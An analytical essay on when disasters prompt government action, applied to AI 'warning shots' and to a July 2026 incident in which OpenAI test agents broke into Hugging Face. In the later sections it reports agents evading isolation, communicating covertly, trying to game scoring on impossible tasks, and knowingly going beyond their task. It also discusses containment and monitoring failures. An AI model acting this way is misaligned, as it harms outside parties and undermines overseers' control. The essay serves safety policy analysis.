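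### How an event becomes a policy

The political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people involved in American health and transport policy, developed one of the most widely used accounts of when governments act. He described three largely independent "streams": the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists have prepared, and the political mood. A *policy window* opens, usually briefly, when someone can attach an available proposal to a pressing problem while politicians are receptive.

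A disaster can open a policy window by forcing a problem onto the government's agenda. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, defines a *potential focusing event* as one that is rare, causes harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. An AI near miss could qualify, but probably not if the company told regulators months before it told the public.

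*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), which studied natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda. The government action that follows is harder to predict. Birkland originally assumed that a disaster would make its causes clearer and so narrow the debate about remedies, but later came to doubt this.

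The hijackers of September 11, 2001 had carried weapons through airport checkpoints and entered cockpits whose doors did not lock. Congress eventually dealt with both weaknesses, but the most immediate result of the attacks was the Patriot Act, a collection of criminal-justice and intelligence powers. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many of these powers for years. Congress had passed the act and created a Department of Homeland Security well before the official commission on the attacks reported in 2004.

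After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, music, parents and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security, largely because it had the power to pass those measures. In both cases the event drew attention to the problem, but lawmakers based the content of the laws on existing proposals and existing powers. Even after experiencing a disaster, a government still has to rely mostly on description to choose a remedy.

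Several events close together can have more effect than one, because people can dismiss a single accident as a fluke more easily than two. Kingdon interviewed transport specialists over several years, and they mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the following year.

Policy can also stay the same for decades. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's explanation that a settled group holds a "policy monopoly", controlling how everyone else defines an issue and who gets a say in it. If the group loses that control, policy can change abruptly, and people may credit a disaster with a change that was already under way.

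### What voters reward

Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. Healy and Malhotra (2009) argue in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that voters are partly responsible for this imbalance. They compared spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote. They detected no gain from spending on preparedness.

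Yet preparedness was a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, just over $7 for each dollar spent. Including later years, and allowing for interest and for the ageing of flood defences and other works, they put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar. The $7 estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range from about $1.60 to $13. The next project a government chose might also be less useful than the average past one.

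Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and not when it provided shared benefits such as clearing debris. So some of their apparent indifference to prevention may be a preference for money they receive themselves. This is hard to test because almost no preparedness spending went directly to individuals. Or voters may undervalue prevention because they know when they have received a cheque but never see the flood that a levee prevented. In the terms used in laboratory studies, the damage they would have suffered without the levee is a forgone payoff.

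A very prominent disaster can temporarily change what voters want. In January 2005 Californian officials described the levees in the state's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. Californian voters had seen the flood only on the news, but 64% of them approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control in 2006. The measure passed easily even in Los Angeles, which had little to gain from it directly.

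In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, and engineers had repaired some of the damage by then, so concern probably fell less than these figures suggest. Work approved while concern is high can also take longer to finish than the concern lasts. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the government began an expanded programme of flood defences, due for completion in 1978. It was still unfinished when Katrina struck 40 years later.

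Other research suggests that politicians may misjudge voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), reports that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators respond to what they believe voters want, but are more willing to fund relief than preparedness. This doesn't necessarily contradict Healy and Malhotra, because someone can support preparedness when a researcher asks about it and still not think of it when voting.

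### Officials and experts

Nobody appears to have run the standard description–experience experiments on ministers or legislators. The closest evidence, from other professionals, suggests that expertise does not remove the effect of how people learn about a risk. NASA staff and disaster specialists misjudged near misses much as other people did, and doctors who watched a simulation of opioid harms later reported prescribing slightly less than doctors who read the numbers.

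Senior officials probably rely on description more than most people do, because they work from briefings and formal risk assessments. If they behaved like people who read the odds of a gamble, they would give too much weight to rare disasters with stated probabilities. Yet their governments spend little on preparedness, which suggests that incentives matter more than misperception, although officials may also discount what they read. In a review of biases that could affect AI safety, Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that developers and policymakers may plan only for harms that come to mind easily. They base this prediction on research on other topics and propose studies to test it.

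### Five events and what governments did

Five events that often come up in arguments about AI differ greatly in the harm they caused and in what followed.

| Event | Harm | Was the cause clear? | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | None | Yes | More American spending on science and education | Less than a year |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Too small to measure | Yes | Stricter American safety rules | Already under way |
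| Ozone hole, announced in 1985 | Nothing people could see or feel | Yes, after further measurements | Treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible | Two years, or 13 from the first scientific warning |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | About 30 early deaths and perhaps 9,000 later ones | Yes, despite initial Soviet secrecy | Two treaties, and the closure of Italy's reactors | Five months for the treaties |
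| COVID-19, from 2019 | Millions of deaths | Disputed | Little new control of risky virus research, and a weak pandemic treaty | More than five years for the treaty |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island reinforced a turn against nuclear power that had begun years earlier, although many people believe the accident destroyed the American nuclear industry. AI Impacts notes that before the accident, the government had set up a stricter regulator in 1975 and companies had cancelled many planned plants. Baumgartner and Jones consider nuclear power to have been practically dead as an option by 1974, when the group that had promoted it lost control of the issue.

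The industry could even present the accident as a success, because backup systems had prevented a worse one. Birkland contrasts this with the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. After television showed the spill's dead birds and blackened beaches, oil companies became less willing to appear before Congress, whereas nuclear companies were ready to discuss an accident with no visible damage. An AI company whose system nearly caused a disaster would be in the same position as the nuclear companies.

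Reassuring people was much harder after Chernobyl. Swedish monitors detected the fallout within two days, and the Soviet government could not conceal the accident for long. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and the Soviet Union as a member, which helps explain how governments agreed on two treaties in five months. But even this famous success was mainly about responding to accidents. The treaties require countries to warn one another of accidents and help one another afterwards, but they did not make reactors safer.

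The ozone treaty is the best example of governments preventing harm because of a description. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Governments signed a general agreement in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica, and agreed to binding limits in 1987. Nobody had to suffer from the hole to learn about it, but scientists could measure it, and the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. Scientists have no equivalent measurement to support warnings about AI catastrophe, and halting AI development would cost companies far more than replacing CFCs did.

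Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Congress passed a major education law. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times its pre-launch level, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. The alarm led to more government investment in science, so Sputnik is a poor precedent for assuming that alarm will produce restraint.

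COVID-19 killed far more people than the other four events combined. It led to rapid vaccine development and a treaty, but the treaty has no enforcement powers and the United States is not part of it. Researchers still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. That possibility alone might have justified stricter control of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but AI Impacts found no significant change in policy by 2023. The pandemic does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, because it spread over months and affected nearly everybody instead of one community.

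The amount of harm is therefore a poor predictor of how governments respond. In these cases they acted most effectively when the cause was clear, an institution was ready and the remedy was affordable. But five cases can't show which of these conditions matters, since all of them were present for the ozone treaty and several were missing in the response to COVID-19.

### Why famous cases mislead

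People who compile lists of warning shots tend to remember the ones that led to reform. Suppose that 10 of 200 serious accidents lead to reform, and that historians write about 90% of those ten but only 5% of the others. A reader will find about nine accidents that led to reform and nine or ten that didn't. Reform will seem to follow about half of all accidents, when it actually follows 5% of them.

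People can also make the opposite mistake, by dismissing an event that later contributes to a success. AI Impacts lists three scandals in American medical research that became public in 1964, 1971 and 1972. The first led mainly to hearings, lawsuits and some new hospital committees. After the other two, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which led to ethics review boards for research on people at federally funded institutions. Someone judging the first scandal in 1970 would have seen only its modest results, but it may have made Congress more willing to act after the later two.

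A better test includes countries exposed to disasters whether or not they changed policy afterwards. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. Each government had graded its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. The researchers compared the change in grades between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of floods, storms and other natural hazards in the earlier period. They judged severity against each country's own history, so that an ordinary year in a cyclone-prone country did not count as a shock.

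About three quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters did not report more progress. The relationship between disasters and reported progress was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan were both rich countries that had suffered unusually severe disasters, but Chile's average grade rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly changed.

The study relies on governments grading themselves, which is a weakness. A disaster can reveal that a country's plans were worse than its officials had thought, and an honest government would then lower its grade even while improving its policies. Japan may also have had less room for improvement. The study measures disasters by their damage and number, so it does not rule out large effects from the few that dominate the news for months. But it is good evidence against expecting a typical disaster to produce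 better prevention. It also fits Birkland's finding, since an event can reach the top of the agenda without leading to a new policy.

### Whether an AI disaster would prompt the right response

Some researchers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI have listed conditions for a successful warning shot. It must be likely to happen while there is still time to act, and it must be sudden, surprising and disturbing. People must recognise that AI caused it and turn against further AI development instead of demanding more of it. Someone must also have a suitable policy ready. The researchers applied most of these conditions to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks, and concluded that there may be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

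In the pandemic example, investigators might never discover that AI had helped someone design the virus, and the public might want better AI to develop a vaccine. A cyberattack could lead governments to buy AI defences. An impressive military use of AI could make every country want the same weapon.

Sputnik supports the condition about turning against the technology. It was sudden, surprising and easy to attribute, but it accelerated the space race. The ozone hole is evidence that not every condition on the list is necessary. Nobody could feel it, and scientists had predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, yet it helped bring about one of the most successful environmental treaties. The number of warning shots also matters. If success required seven independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, a single event would have a 21% chance of succeeding, but five events would have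 a 69% chance of producing at least one success. The real figure for five events would probably be lower, because a political climate that makes one warning shot fail is likely to make the next one fail too.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that an event persuades only people who already have some idea of what it would mean. In their example, an AI system kills intensive-care patients in many hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on a different explanation. Campaigners who want such an event to matter must therefore explain the danger beforehand, as they would if they expected no warning shot.

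The arguments after Columbine fit this account, because people saw the shooting as evidence of whatever they already believed was wrong with the country. But after Three Mile Island, both the industry and its critics had explanations ready, which suggests that preparing people to interpret an event does not make them agree about it. The radiation detectors in Sweden suggest a different kind of preparation, which is to keep independent records of what AI systems do. Such records could establish the cause of a disaster before people settled on competing explanations.

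Yudkowsky and Soares write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots" in *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that humanity survived would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that the solution was a more intelligent model that would recognise and refuse such requests.

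They also argue that developers could not learn enough from a failure. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and redesign it. AI developers train their models instead of building them part by part. When a model misbehaves, they usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly what went wrong.

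Critics reply that AI development has been more gradual and uneven than early arguments assumed. Companies replace their models frequently, so a model with its own aims might act too early because it expected to be replaced. A model can also be very good at one part of a plan and very bad at another. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that AI systems can cause alarming failures that people survive. Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny this, and disagree with the critics mainly about whether governments would draw conclusions about much stronger systems from the failures of weaker ones. The ozone treaty shows that governments can act on this kind of extrapolation when they trust the science behind it, but AI specialists disagree far more than atmospheric chemists did by 1987.

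Competition could defeat a warning shot even if everyone understood it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two developers racing to build advanced AI. A disaster would hurt both of them, whoever caused it. Learning that a disaster would be worse therefore reduces the value of leading the race and the value of following by the same amount, and the advantage of leading stays the same:

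(gain from leading − disaster cost) − (gain from following − disaster cost) = gain from leading − gain from following

If a developer believes it is safer than its rival, a warning shot gives it another reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 20% chance. By its own estimate, winning the race then lowers the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. If a warning shot doubles its estimate of the harm a disaster would do, the benefit it sees in winning also doubles.

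In the model, a warning shot changes the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could, for example, make developers liable for damage or share out the winner's profits. The cancellation depends on each developer choosing alone. If both could agree to stop and verify that the other had stopped, a worse disaster would make the agreement more valuable to both. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first nuclear test ban in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but they went on building nuclear weapons.

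### Acting before a disaster

A more optimistic argument is that political leaders do not need a disaster to make them act on AI, because an AI catastrophe would kill them too. With most dangers, politicians can wait until public anger forces them to act. If they understood that a single AI failure could kill everyone, they might treat it like the threat of war. Governments recognised the destructive power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and soon after the Second World War both superpowers said they wanted to abolish these weapons.

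That example supports only part of the argument. Governments that understood the atomic bomb from description responded by building it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* recounts how mistrust defeated the early American plan for international control, and how effective treaties came only after two decades of escalation and the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders who fear a technology may fear a rival having it even more. COVID-19 also endangered leaders personally, and several became seriously ill, yet governments invested little in preventing the next pandemic. But it never threatened to kill all of them, so it is a weak test of how they would respond to an extinction risk they believed in.

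Many people who disagree about whether warning shots will work agree that governments should prepare for them. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that competition between the United States and China has made strong global rules almost impossible for now, and that it may take a crisis to change this. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, with agreed limits on what AI may do. They also recommend giving national AI safety institutes authority to act in a crisis once specified conditions are met, building the technical means to shut down a model, and setting up emergency communication channels between rival governments.

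AI companies would need similar arrangements. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that the leading developers have their own triggers for stricter safeguards, but lack explicit plans for some crises that cross company or sector boundaries. One such crisis is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Without plans, the companies would have their most important discussions for the first time during the emergency.

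The historical evidence that preparation helps is fairly good. After both Chernobyl and the 2007–08 financial crisis, governments could build on existing institutions and expertise. *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* reports that some people who had planned for a sudden crisis found the planning very helpful in July 2026, though this is informal testimony from people who favour planning. Preparation also has limits. The World Health Organization and international health rules existed before COVID-19, but governments still competed for vaccines and argued about the origin of the virus.

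Preparation also helps people whose proposals don't address the cause of the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before the September 2001 attacks, then used the attacks as a reason to do it. They suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to get superintelligence banned. Even supporters of a ban could worry about this strategy, because a company could use the same disaster to get public money for faster development.

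### The danger of overreaction

Governments can also do too much after a frightening event, or act against the wrong target. Healy and Malhotra think voters generally neglect prevention, but they suggest that the United States may have given airline security too much attention after 2001. Voters can see airport checks, so politicians get credit for them whether or not they are worth the cost.

Opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans amounted to a moratorium. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease, which spread because farmers fed cattle meat and bone meal, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep among the events that contributed, but rates both as having little relevance to genetically modified food. Opposition might have grown anyway, since these foods were reaching European shops at about the same time. But if the link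 is real, a scandal over one technology helped to restrict another, and a disaster involving an AI weapon could similarly lead to rules on AI in medicine.

The reaction to the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 is harder to judge. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some, while Germany decided to close its own permanently. One modelled estimate of the eventual cancer deaths from the radiation is about 130. If coal and gas replaced the lost electricity, the extra air pollution may have killed more people than the radiation will on that estimate. Supporters of the closures could answer that the accident had revealed a risk of much worse accidents, and that its death toll doesn't measure that risk.

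Whether a precaution is excessive depends on its cost and on the true probability of the harm, and a vivid event may reveal very little about that probability. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion a year and halve the chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion. The rule is worth having if that chance is above 2% a year. If the chance is really 0.5% but a frightening incident makes people think it is 10%, they will spend $10 billion a year to prevent an average of $2.5 billion in losses. They will make the opposite mistake if a long quiet period convinces them that a 10% chance is only 0.5%, and reject a rule that would prevent an average of $50 billion in losses a year.

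People can overestimate a danger even when no incident has occurred. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that frequent headlines about human extinction could make it seem more likely than the evidence warrants, because repetition makes claims more believable. Having no extinction to recall lowers people's estimates, and companies' repeated assurances that their products are safe can do the same. Neither the headlines nor the assurances reliably show how large the danger is.

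The conditions that let governments pass strong rules in a crisis also let them pass bad ones. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to shorten the time for decisions and weaken the vetoes that currently block agreement. But vetoes and slow debate also stop governments from passing harmful laws. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress legislated quickly, before anyone had completed an investigation. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves warn about panic and misattribution, and want any emergency powers to remain under democratic control.

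People who worry most about extinction can reply that a government can repeal a mistaken rule, but nobody can undo an extinction. This is a strong argument for accepting some unnecessary precautions, but not every precaution. Delaying useful medical systems could lead to deaths, and a ban in one country could move development to a less careful one. Bad rules can also last for decades if companies and officials come to depend on them. If the mere possibility of extinction outweighed every drawback, the argument would support any measure that someone said might prevent it, including measures that contradict one another.

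In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reduce both complacency and overreaction. They worry about what they call the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Their proposal is modelled on an American programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium through Atlanta. For AI, one team would write detailed accounts of possible disasters, and a separate team of insurance specialists would estimate how likely and how costly each one was. Separating the teams should make it harder for people who write a gripping story to also decide how probable it is.

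If the specialists expected a particular AI disaster to happen once in 500 years and cost $200 billion, the average loss would be $400 million a year. Spending $5 billion a year to prevent that disaster alone would then be excessive, however vividly someone had described it. But the calculation depends on the estimate of once in 500 years, and the specialists would have no record of past losses to check that estimate against if the disaster had never happened.

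## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the response to it

Nuclear accidents, satellites and pandemics are only analogies for an AI warning shot. In July 2026, AI systems being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in did little damage, but it led to a Senate investigation, lawsuits and months of argument about what it meant.

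### What happened and who knew

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company tested how well its models could exploit software flaws, and ran the test without many of the safeguards on its public products. Each agent worked on one task and was supposed to have no contact with the other agents or the internet. They got around both restrictions, and some went on to break into Hugging Face. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

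METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They had found a way to cheat but wrongly believed that the scoring software would catch them, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

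The two companies learned of these events at different times:

| Date | What people knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responded to an outage that agents had caused, without realising that agents were communicating |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected and stopped an intruder |
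| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, not knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July, so OpenAI took nine days to connect its models to the attack. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

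Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI said that its own customers' data and products were unaffected, but that agents had also gained full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI later found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

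METR's investigation was independent but narrow. It covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and left out OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it points this out. METR also relied on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it says these tools are often unreliable. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

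### Loss of control, poor containment or hype

Some experts saw the break-in as an early case of AI escaping human control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked in an interview with Booth what to expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the break-in a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

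The agents' recorded reasoning supports this interpretation. Some noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on, while others refused to take part. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during the research model's training, which had rewarded some of the cheating. If the problem lies in what models learn to do, developers need to change the training, for example by rewarding a model for stopping when a task is impossible. Campaigners who doubt that developers can do this reliably want to stop development. In response to the incident, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI.

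Many security specialists instead saw the break-in as an ordinary failure of containment. Klonick quotes one of them, Dan Guido, calling it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit the safety of nuclear plants, told Booth that OpenAI had never truly sealed off the test environment, because the agents could use a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. On this view, developers should adopt similar security standards and watch their tests more closely.

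OpenAI's follow-up tests give this view some support. When the company ran the research exercise with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong when it ran these tests, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

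The two interpretations are compatible. Suppose a model tries to break into other systems in one run out of 100, and safeguards reduce this to one in 10,000. A company that runs the model a million times should still expect 100 attempts. Better containment would make each attempt less likely to succeed, and better training would reduce the number of attempts.

Klonick objects that OpenAI's first announcement presented a failure of the company's own controls as evidence of how capable its models were. She does not think OpenAI staged the break-in, but she argues that this account encourages politicians to regulate an unstoppable machine when they should be regulating a careless company. She thinks a legal power to switch models off would address the wrong problem, and would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for work inside the laboratories,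 and liability for harm to outsiders.

The dates support part of her argument. An emergency switch is useless until somebody knows there is an emergency, and OpenAI did not make the connection to Hugging Face until after the main attack. But the bill she criticises, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also require large developers to report safety incidents, which is one of her own proposals. In a statement published four weeks after her article, OpenAI admitted that staff had missed early signs and that the relevant monitoring was not running.

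Some critics went further. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that one reader dismissed the whole incident as a marketing pitch, and answers that OpenAI had failed to notice its models hacking a partner for several days and that law enforcement was involved. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the agents were coordinating as instructed. OpenAI and METR both contradict this, since the agents should have been isolated from one another. Higgins is right, however, that METR did not examine the safeguards, so outsiders still depend heavily on OpenAI's word about them.

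### The fight over open-weight models

The incident also added new arguments to an older dispute about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, safeguards on the commercial models it first used blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

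*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how quickly the industry used this example. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models. Three days later, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an alliance to develop open tools for cyber defence. Many safety advocates drew the opposite lesson. Open-weight models are thought to be only three to six months behind the best closed ones, users can sometimes remove their safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

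Anthropic did not join the alliance. Its head, Dario Amodei, said he would oppose a ban on open-weight models but wanted the government to test all models above a certain level of ability before release. Such testing would not have prevented the break-in, because the research model mainly responsible was never going to be released. The ban would not have prevented it either, because OpenAI's models were closed.

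The dispute also predates OpenAI's disclosure. Perrigo cites an Axios report from 20 July, the day before the disclosure, that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. The break-in made the argument more urgent, but both sides mostly used it to support positions they already held, much as Americans did after Columbine.

### How OpenAI changed course

OpenAI delayed some of its own work in response. Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that the company had halted some training and announced new security rules. On 26 August OpenAI called the incident "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world" and said that its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold. It promised to slow the development of new abilities when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. It also made monitoring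 compulsory for many internal tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A company gives up more by pausing than by making a statement, so the pause is better evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously. But OpenAI also attributed its tighter safeguards to the expected ability of its forthcoming Astra model, so some of the changes might have happened without the break-in.

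OpenAI may have ignored earlier warnings. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report of 29 September about two employees who had emailed executives months before the break-in, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to the employees, executives replied that testing had to go ahead quickly to keep model releases on time, and added no new protections.

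If this account is accurate, OpenAI's executives did little when they had only a description of the danger, then changed their practices after experiencing it. Research on description and experience suggests that people who had already run many tests without a serious accident would behave this way. Executives who understood the risk and accepted it to meet a deadline would probably have behaved the same way. The report relies on messages seen by the newspaper and on employees who were not authorised to speak, and it does not indicate how likely the executives thought an accident was.

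### Bills, hearings and lawsuits

Within a day, on 22 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, and to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. Companies would have to build ways to slow or shut down these models, and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the government could also order restrictions or a shutdown itself. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

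In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Hawley thought it was reckless to keep testing after staff had detected the behaviour. Senators from both parties demanded information, and so did a coalition of 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

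Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Hobbhahn told the senators that recent incidents were warning shots and that people might be less lucky next time. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged them to consider making developers liable for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure even if no one had been careless.

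The senators disagreed more about whether the United States could risk slowing down than about the danger. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts its internet, would let AI agents run out of control. As in the model of two competing developers, someone can take a warning shot seriously and still see a reason to keep racing.

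On 29 September a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI said the case had no merit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a broader case on 16 November. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state filed it in San Francisco and accused OpenAI of operating without proper safeguards. The state also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*) and obstructed state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet tested these allegations. If the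 state wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to prevent such accidents, even without a new law.

There is less to report from other countries. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that the incident prompted pleas in Berlin and London, as well as Washington, to slow AI development. These pleas show that the incident reached the political agenda abroad, but not that any government changed its policy.

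### What the break-in caused and what was already under way

Several measures that people might credit to the incident began before it. In June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. That month OpenAI also agreed to a government request to delay the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the break-in. The federal framework for voluntary testing before release dates from June as well. All these measures concern the public release of models, whereas the break-in happened during an internal test.

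| Response | Likely connection to the incident |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause and new monitoring rules | Probably a result of it, although concern about a coming model also contributed |
| Hawley's investigation and the two lawsuits | Direct results |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The incident probably set the timing, but one day is too short to write most bills |
| Campaign for open-weight models | An older dispute that the incident intensified |
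| Federal export controls and release testing | Began earlier |

The incident exposed a gap in existing law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI so had no duty under them to disclose the break-in. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it. A threshold this high excludes most near misses, which regulators could learn from before a disaster. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator, raised the same concern at the hearing, saying that many incidents involving AI agents may never become public.

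### "The system held" or "we almost failed"

OpenAI handled the first signs much as people do when a near miss reassures them. An employee told Booth that models had escaped from test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the hole. In early July the security team did this again, removing the exposed credentials after the outage, rebuilding the damaged service and letting testing resume. By 8 July agents were using a new message board. BP had similarly kept the Texas City refinery running after repeated vapour releases without changing the design that caused them. But OpenAI's security leaders did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, so poor communication may explain their decision better than complacency.

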